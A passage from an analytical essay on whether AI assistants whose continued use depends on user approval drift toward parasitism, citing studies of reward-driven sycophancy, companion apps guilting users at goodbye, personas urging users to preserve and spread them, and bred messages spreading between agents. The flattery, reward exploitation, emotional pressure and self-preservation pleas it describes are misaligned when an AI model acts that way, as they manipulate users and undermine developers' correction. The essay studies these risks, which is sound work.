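Meta has trained a model on the reactions of real users, with milder effects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can leave on a reply from the company's chatbot. About one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a separate model to predict which replies would earn a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

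The researchers tested each version on users, with at least a million prompts per version. The version that gave hearts a small weight in its reward received 9.7 per cent more hearts than a version that gave them none, and the version with a larger weight received 28 per cent more. If users left 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to begin with, these increases would bring the number to about 11 and 13. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Too much weight on hearts could also teach a model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which exploited users' habit of leaving a heart at the end of a conversation. Both versions scored somewhat worse on safety. The larger weight also clearly reduced helpfulness, but the smaller one hardly did.

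So rewarding a model for users' approval doesn't always produce the manipulation that Williams and colleagues saw. Their simulated users strongly rewarded harmful behaviour and nothing else restrained the model, whereas Meta gave hearts a minor role. A company under commercial pressure could increase that role, possibly with results like those in El and Zou's simulated markets. There, training models for engagement on social media raised engagement by 7.5 per cent and almost tripled the amount of disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

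### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The company described the updated model's replies as overly flattering or agreeable in its release records, which Wu (2026) cites in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model's memory of past conversations may also have made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI released the update after automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

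This is a developer's account of its own mistake, and the company had changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It is still the clearest public case of a widely used model becoming more flattering after its maker gave users' approval more weight, and the users who tried the new version in the trial liked it.

More recent work suggests that human ratings are only part of the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a fault only when the user needed correction or at least caution. They examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often in all three, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was right, for instance because the user had the facts straight.

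The preference for agreeable replies also depended on who was choosing. When users made moral or personal claims that didn't hold up, voters on a public website that ranks chatbots favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. Paid raters in five countries, recruited to reflect a diversity of values, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2 points. A company could therefore reduce flattery by choosing its raters carefully, but Ana's assistant would have only one rater, who is also the person it might flatter.

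Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect when a model had information about its user. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The profiles and questions were artificial, but the effect appeared without any rating or reward. An assistant with five years of memories might flatter Ana simply because those memories include her opinions.

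### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Users choose to give approval, but an app that earns money from advertisements or subscriptions can also gain from time that they didn't mean to spend. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. In three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye 12 to 23 per cent of the time, and more often in long conversations.

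The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged the replies. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. In some, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted that it had something left to tell. In others, it described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellbeing service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies pressured the user to stay.

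The contrast with Flourish fits the view that how a company makes money affects how its chatbots behave, but Flourish is only one app. Chai and PolyBuzz both carried advertisements and sold extras, yet their rates differed more than fourfold. The test also doesn't show whether anyone trained the chatbots to cling to users. A model playing a devoted companion might copy that behaviour from fiction.

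De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. When the chatbot simply said goodbye back, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four cruder tactics kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds. People stayed after the hint because they were curious, and after other tactics because they were angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept talking, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

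In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. But an extra minute and a half isn't much time, and nobody measured whether it left anyone worse off.

The final experiment bears most directly on whether users will leave bad assistants. The researchers showed 1,137 adults one of these exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell and 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. After the hint, it was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell. These were opinions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that crude tactics would make users more likely to leave and that the hint, the most effective tactic, would not.

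### Four weeks with a chatbot

Longer trials give a better idea of how such conversations affect people's lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

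None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. This may mean that heavy use harmed them, or that people who were already struggling turned to the chatbot more. Every condition involved using a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether people would have done better without one. Still, the results are a reason not to base an assistant's renewal on how much time its user spends with it, since the heaviest users in this trial were doing worst.

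In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models became less engaging over a month and left people no healthier. The trial also tracked attachment by asking participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness rose in every group, but faster with relationship-seeking models. By the end, people who had used them were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future, on a 100-point scale.

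Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether they had come to like the model more or less, and to miss it more or less. The largest group, 45 per cent, liked it more and missed it more. Another 14 per cent liked it more without missing it more. But 23 per cent missed it more although they liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence.

Relationship-seeking models produced about one extra case of this kind for every 23 users, or roughly 25 cases per 100 people instead of 21. When people also talked about their feelings instead of politics, there was one extra case for every 11 users. The statistical evidence for the first result is only moderately strong, and a month is too short to show whether the pattern lasts.

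If a company kept whichever model people would miss most, the advantage of relationship-seeking models would grow over time. Users' tastes set some limit on this, since appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and the most intense version put people off. On a scale where the most intense version scored 1 and the peak was at 0.5, the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3. Competition for attachment could therefore make models more relationship-seeking before users began to object.

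The evidence on emotional support is mixed. People who spent the month talking about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Compared with a separate group who had used the AI only once, people who talked about politics did a little better and those who talked about personal matters did about the same. The researchers hadn't assigned people at random to the month-long and single-use studies, but the pattern suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard.

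### What users approve of in real conversations

Trials measure averages, so they can miss rare but serious harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to flag conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. They call this disempowerment potential, rather than disempowerment, because a single conversation rarely shows what happened afterwards.

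Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or invent facts, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. That would be 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance, or wrote every message for a user to send in a romantic relationship. Users usually asked for this. Claude most often distorted users' picture of reality by endorsing what they already believed, and much less often by making things up.

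Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. But ratings were well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words in a way that didn't fit the user's own values. In those conversations, people often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had written.

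That difference matters for any system that depends on its user's opinion. Ana can mark her assistant down for a letter she regrets sending, but not for a false belief she still holds.

Ratings often affect training indirectly, through a preference model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, collected 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the full set. The preference model therefore didn't show the preference for disempowering replies that the raw ratings suggested, but it didn't select against them either.

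The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the study. People who rate conversations aren't typical of all users, and the flagged conversations might have earned even better ratings if Claude had handled them well. Flagged cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this might reflect a change in who gave ratings or in what people were willing to disclose.

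### Attachment and the survival of GPT-4o

GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of users' attachment keeping a model in service. According to Wu, it had been the default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025. Users' protests led OpenAI to restore it, and it remained available for about six more months, until its retirement on 13 February 2026.

Users wanted GPT-4o back for various reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about the first removal and found signs of personal attachment, such as companionship, in 27 per cent of them. Other users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign up to March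 2026 and found that people also objected to how OpenAI had made its decisions.

These posts come from people who cared enough to campaign, so they can't show how most users felt.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, a warm manner can help a model persist through selection, even if the model has no wish to survive.

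But the selection was weak in GPT-4o's case. OpenAI retired the model in 2026 with about two weeks' notice, despite protests. The service had more than 800 million weekly users, so the 0.1 per cent who still chose GPT-4o each day could have been hundreds of thousands of people. The company had also begun to treat users' attachment as a fault. Wu notes that it counted reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

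### Personas that asked for help to survive

In September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about cases in which a chatbot took on a persona, often a mystical one, and its user began to act on its behalf. She gathered the cases largely from public posts on Reddit. Users published prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also shared texts meant to preserve a persona or carry it over to another model, and some campaigned for AI rights. The personas often urged users to do these things. Such cases became common in the spring of 2025, and most involved GPT-4o.

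If Lopez is right, a persona can persist without its developer's help or any change to a model's weights, as long as a user copies the text that brings it back. A persona that persuades its user to do this will spread further than one that tells its user to see friends. Such a persona would resemble a parasite much more closely than a model that people simply miss does.

She found her cases by searching public posts, so they can't show how common such cases are. Suppose that one mystical persona in 100 urges its user to post about it, and that users hardly ever post otherwise. Almost all the personas found in a search would then be ones that urged their users to post, even though 99 in 100 do not. Posts also show only one side of a user's life, so they are poor evidence of how much harm the personas did.

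Much of what she saw has a simpler explanation. In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was unusually likely to flatter its users and agree with them. If many people interested in mysticism asked it whether it was conscious, it might have given them all similar answers, including the kind of plea for survival that machines make in fiction. The personas would then resemble one another because the same model produced them, even if they never spread from user to user. This would also explain why so many cases appeared at about the same time.

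Other models can produce some of the same behaviour, which is evidence against blaming GPT-4o alone. *Mind Viruses* (2026) includes sample conversations about AI welfare between agents that run on other models. In one, an agent worried that it was putting its continuity at risk, and another agent described their conversation as "seeding the next generation of models". These are selected examples from an artificial setting, so they can't show how often such talk occurs. Sharma and colleagues found that some people with romantic attachments to Claude built systems of files to preserve its identity across conversations. They don't suggest in their summary that Claude had asked for this.

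GPT-4o's training may explain why the cases appeared when they did, while the wider habit of treating a chatbot as someone to protect has other sources. Both explanations could be partly right, because training could have produced many personas and users' reposting could have favoured those that asked to be spread. Lopez's cases aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Doing so would require following particular texts from user to user to see whether people copied later versions more readily.

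### If the reward followed welfare more closely

The case against approval and attachment is strong enough that nobody should tie an assistant's persistence to either alone. The case against a better measure of welfare is much weaker, and one of the experiments offers some support for shared fate. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users, 98 per cent of whom rewarded sound advice. The model learned to exploit the rest, but it gave sound advice to the users whose ratings followed their interests.

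Critics can reply that this model had behaved well before its training began, so the ratings only had to preserve that behavior. They can also point to the booking task, where the researchers improved the reward by filtering out one kind of harm and the model then produced another that the filter missed. A welfare measure that covered Ana's health and savings but not her friendships might similarly shift the harm to those friendships.

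A company could directly test the effect of tying an assistant's persistence to its user's welfare. It would start with identical assistants and renew one group based on users' ratings and another based on a delayed, independent assessment of each user's welfare, while a third group would face no renewal decision. After several rounds, researchers would give the surviving assistants to new users and compare those users with people who had no assistant, using outcomes that hadn't affected renewal. If the assistants renewed for welfare had merely learned to raise their assessment scores, their users would do no better on those outcomes than people without an assistant.

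## Whether evidence from evolution carries over to AI systems

Until someone runs such a trial, both sides must take much of their evidence from biology. Supporters of shared fate point to the amoebae whose bacteria became less harmful, and critics point to the infected ant that outlives its nest-mates until a woodpecker eats it. AI systems differ from symbionts in ways that weaken some of these comparisons and make others more worrying.

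### Planning, design, copying and welfare

A symbiont can't work out what would help it persist. A variant that persists better has to arise by chance and then outgrow its rivals, which is why *Wolbachia* took up to 200 fly generations to become less of a burden on the females that carry it. But an assistant that can plan could start trying to influence Ana's answers before the next review.

Planning can also lead to cooperation sooner. An assistant might decide against a trick because it foresees that the trick would win one more renewal but lead Ana to cancel a year later. But foresight prevents only the harm that an agent can prevent by itself. The two apps that competed for Ana's attention could both foresee her exhaustion and still press her as hard as before, because whichever held back alone would lose some of her attention to the other.

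Unlike any host, developers can also choose what to train a system for, inspect it and retrain it. A pea plant can only starve a nodule that has already failed to deliver nitrogen. If tests showed that Ana's assistant was muddling its users' bills, the company could correct the fault in every copy overnight. Developers might therefore need only a week to end the kind of manipulation that has lasted for millions of years in insects.

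But peas are the hosts, and they evolved sanctions because those sanctions benefited them. A developer isn't the host, and its control over an assistant benefits the developer, which may earn more if the bills stay muddled. Central control also lets a mistake reach everyone at once, as it did when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, whereas a harmful strain of bacteria has to spread from host to host.

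AI systems are also copied differently from organisms. Natural selection needs individuals that vary, resemble their parents, and leave different numbers of offspring, but copies of a model's weights are identical. In the example of 1,000 assistants, once version A had replaced version B, further reviews would change nothing until the company introduced another version. At one new model a year, five years would allow five rounds of selection, whereas the bacteria in the amoebae went through more than 500 generations in 14 months.

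This makes it unlikely that renewals alone would shape an assistant as finely as evolution has shaped *Wolbachia*. But companies choose what goes into the next version, and they keep and imitate what succeeds. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch how many people used the model in deciding when to retire it. Training a single model is also much more direct than mutation, because it calculates how to adjust the weights to improve a score.

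The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's AI systems as having "persistence without descent", meaning that they carry improvements from one version to the next without having offspring. Rainey compares this to the inheritance of acquired traits, as if a blacksmith's children were born with the muscles he had built at work. Critics therefore have less reason to fear that parasites will evolve unnoticed among identical copies of a model, but more reason to fear a flawed score, because training can quickly exploit it.

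Finally, biologists usually measure how well a symbiont and its host are doing by their growth or offspring. By that measure, an assistant that talked Ana into having four children she didn't want would be a mutualist. Tying an assistant to Ana's welfare also requires someone to judge her welfare, while the aphid's tie to *Buchnera* works without a judge. But a company can choose to reward things that natural selection doesn't act on, such as her friendships or her considered preferences, if it can measure them.

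### Personas as symptoms

*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to test the comparison with parasites. Douglas starts from the mystical chatbot personas that Lopez described, which some users helped to spread, and asks what parasitology predicts about them.

Whether evidence from evolution carries over to AI systems depends on what is being copied, which biologists call the replicator. Douglas argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people. On this view, the persona is a symptom of the pattern, not the replicator itself. A cough is similarly a symptom of a cold, and it helps the virus spread without having any intentions.

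A sincere persona can therefore belong to a harmful pattern. Suppose one text produces a persona that truly wants its user to flourish, and another produces a cynical one. If users repost the first text more often, it will spread further, even if those users lose sleep, friends and money. Douglas suggests that personas which express distress might spread for the same reason, whether or not they feel any. If this is right, a reviewer would learn little from how kind Ana's assistant seems, or even is, and would have to look at what happens to the people who use it.

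Douglas expects the amount of harm to depend on how a pattern spreads:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the person | Expected harm to the person |
|---|---|---|
| A private relationship that lasts for weeks or months | To keep coming back | Low, and perhaps some benefit |
| Public posts | To function well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | To upload the text | Potentially the highest |
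| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Unclear, because harming people no longer slows the spread |

Even the mildest route could be bad for Ana. Douglas worries about personas that win as much devotion as they can while leaving their users just able to function. His comparison of a private relationship to a disease that spreads by close contact is also loose, because a persona that stays with one person isn't infecting anyone else. Selection could still favour personas that last longer, but they might last by making their users dependent.

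The essay makes four predictions. Distinct strains suited to different routes and different kinds of people should appear within about a year. Behaviour that helps a pattern spread, such as asking for continuity, should persist while decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols change. If developers suppress the personas, subtler ones should emerge within months. Cases of harm should increasingly split into many mild ones and some severe ones, with fewer in between, though Douglas is least sure of this.

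Douglas considers the prediction about strains the easiest to disprove and set late 2026 as the time to check it. If the personas still behaved alike, looked alike and attracted the same people, that would be evidence against strong selection. Finding individual personas that used several routes at once would count against the usefulness of the whole comparison.

### Signs of separate strains

The evidence on this prediction is mixed. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez reports that about half the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about the personas since OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Users could also transfer the personas to most other major models. The decline suggests that the personas depended heavily on one model, but a real parasite would also become rarer if it lost its main host. The timing is also a weak test, because GPT-4o returned within days for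 paying users and some people would have lost interest anyway.

Lopez's examples also show much mixing between routes. Users in lasting relationships with these personas posted on the personas' behalf, and many of the manifestos they shared were meant to influence the training of later models. By Douglas's standard, this mixing counts against the comparison, though many of the examples date from 2025, before strains would have had much time to separate.

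*Mind Viruses* comes closer to a controlled test. To breed messages that AI agents would adopt and pass on, the researchers had a language model rewrite them and kept the versions that spread best. Messages bred in a team where every agent could contact every other did poorly when they had to pass through a single go-between. In a long chain of brief meetings, they often survived only in a weakened or distorted form, so the researchers had to breed new ones for that setting. The same breeding method failed when messages had to spread through posts on a mock social network.

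This supports Douglas's claim that what works on one route may fail on another. But the researchers did the selecting, so the experiments show that specialisation can happen under strong selection, not that it has happened among real users. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

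The messages also often changed as agents retold them. One that began by praising American dominance turned into a note about the computer system the agents were running on. It was still spreading, but without the original belief. Selection can't build up a trait over many generations if the trait disappears in the retelling.

Other results reflect how developers had built the agents. Messages promoting AI supremacy spread less readily than messages about whale welfare, and some models rejected the harmful ones altogether. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread, and agents that had received the warning sometimes persuaded others to remove a message they had already adopted. Something in these experiments, probably the models' safety training, selected against harmful messages, whereas Douglas had suggested that nothing would select against harm to people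 once patterns could spread directly between AI systems.

The study also weakens one apparent sign of common descent. Talk of resonance, echoes and frequencies appeared in 22 per cent of the messages that had gone through breeding, but also in 29 per cent of those a language model wrote from scratch. This supports the simpler explanation of Lopez's cases, that the personas look alike because similar models produced them. These themes may still help harmful messages spread, since such messages spread less well on average when the researchers removed the themes.

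If personas still looked alike in late 2026, that would be only modest evidence against the theory. A persona that reached a new user every two weeks would go through 26 generations in a year. Douglas concedes that this may be too few for strains to separate, especially if few people are involved. Researchers could run a more informative test by collecting personas from private chats, public posts and exchanges between AI systems, and having judges rate each persona's harm to users without knowing where it came from. They could then move personas from one route to another to see whether the personas spread less well there.

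### Exploitation without evolution

Several commenters on Douglas's essay doubted that natural selection had much to do with the personas. One attributed them to training. Some users respond eagerly to vague spiritual talk, so a model rewarded for engagement learns to produce it and to steer receptive users towards it. On this account, new cases became much rarer after GPT-4o's withdrawal because the behaviour was in that model's weights.

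Another commenter argued that a capable agent could choose parasitism as a tactic, exploiting people only as long as that helped it reach its goals. A third pointed out that an AI system with a good model of its audience could improve a message directly, without waiting for better versions to spread.

Douglas replied that reasoning and selection can work together, as they do in human culture. People learned safe ways to prepare food by copying what worked, often without knowing why it worked. Similarly, a single AI system might think of only a few ways to spread an idea, while many small variations could uncover others. Selection would also matter if developers became good at screening out bad intentions, because it could still favour well-meaning personas that happened to spread.

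The explanations predict different reactions to a change in the rules. Suppose the company announces that the next review will also count Ana's friendships. An assistant that plans to pass the review should immediately start encouraging her to see her friends. An assistant that acts out of trained habit should behave as before until the company retrains it. If the behavior comes only from selection, the change should take several quarters, as versions that already encouraged friendships replace the others.

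The commenters are probably right about the weights, since developers produce them by training. But this doesn't make shared fate safer, because an assistant that can reason its way to manipulation is more dangerous than one that has to evolve it. On the other hand, an assistant's goals matter more if it reasons. Unlike a bacterium, an assistant that cares about Ana could refuse on principle to exploit her, even when doing so would help it persist.

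Natural selection could become more important if AI agents began to support themselves. Another commenter imagined agents that earn money, pay for their own computing and run copies of themselves. Agents that did this well would multiply, and a developer couldn't remove their bad behavior by retraining the next model. Evidence from evolution would then apply much more directly.

### One individual made of two

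A person and an AI system would share their fate most completely if they reproduced as a single unit. Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised this possibility in a 2025 article, which the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which arose when two kinds of microbe joined and eventually became one organism. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists signs they think point in this direction, including people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

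Reliance alone wouldn't create such an individual. Selection could act on pairs of people and AI systems only if the pairs varied, produced new pairs and passed on their traits. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple rule that would achieve this. Everyone would have to carry an AI device, and when a person had a child, what the parent's device had learned would be copied onto the child's. The child would then inherit both the parent's genes and the parent's AI, without the AI becoming part of anyone's body.

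An experiment that Rainey reports shows that a rule imposed from outside can be enough to start this process. Two strains of a bacterium, one glowing green and the other red, shared 60 small wells. Every two days, the researchers kept the 30 wells closest to an even mixture and used each to start two new ones. Both strains survived under this rule. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over completely within 35 rounds.

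Supporters of shared fate can take encouragement from this, since Ana's review is also an outside rule that has to overcome an advantage, the advantage of neglecting her. But the researchers wanted only a colour, which they could measure exactly.

Inherited devices wouldn't select for Ana's welfare in the same way. Suppose that people paired with one kind of AI rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and have two children, while people paired with another rate theirs at 5 and have three. The ratio of unhappier pairs to happier ones would grow by half each generation. Selection would also be slow. If a generation lasts 25 years and companies replace their models every year, the AI would change 25 times for each round of selection.

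*Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests how something similar could happen faster in business. If a firm stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, other people could copy that system to start similar firms. Competition might then favour the firms that were best at producing such copies, and those firms would tend to keep employees who followed the system's instructions.

Joining two partners also doesn't determine which one will be in control. One of the microbes that formed the complex cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position, even though they created AI. Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute's account, he notes that many such transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but led to more complex and stable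 forms of life.

But a more stable whole isn't necessarily better for its parts. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats what would make such a pair a single mind as a further question. If the pair were not a single mind, Ana would still have a life of her own, which could go badly while the pair succeeded.

### Which lessons carry over

Some lessons from biology depend on organisms reproducing and passing on their differences. One is that symbionts should become milder over hundreds of generations when they can spread only through a host's young. Another is that separate strains should evolve for separate routes of transmission. The exact limits on transfer between hosts, such as those Lynch and colleagues calculated, also depend on inherited differences. A company that trains one model for all its users can't count on these effects to make the model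 benign. They would matter more if the company kept many different versions and repeatedly copied the most successful, or if AI agents began to copy themselves.

Other lessons apply whenever an agent's persistence depends on meeting certain conditions, whether through selection, training or the agent's own plans. The agent will tend to do what meets those conditions, even if that differs from what its principal needs. It has less reason to help if it can persist in other ways, and it may gain as much by making itself hard to leave as by being useful. If being harmless is enough for it to persist, it may never become helpful.

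Shleifer and Vishny describe managers who make themselves hard to replace for much the same reason that a plasmid's poison persists, although no manager inherited the strategy from a more successful one. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, training on ratings taught a chatbot to exploit the few users who rewarded it for doing so, without any competition between strains. Even someone who rejected every comparison with parasites would have to explain why Ana's assistant would behave differently from these managers and this chatbot.
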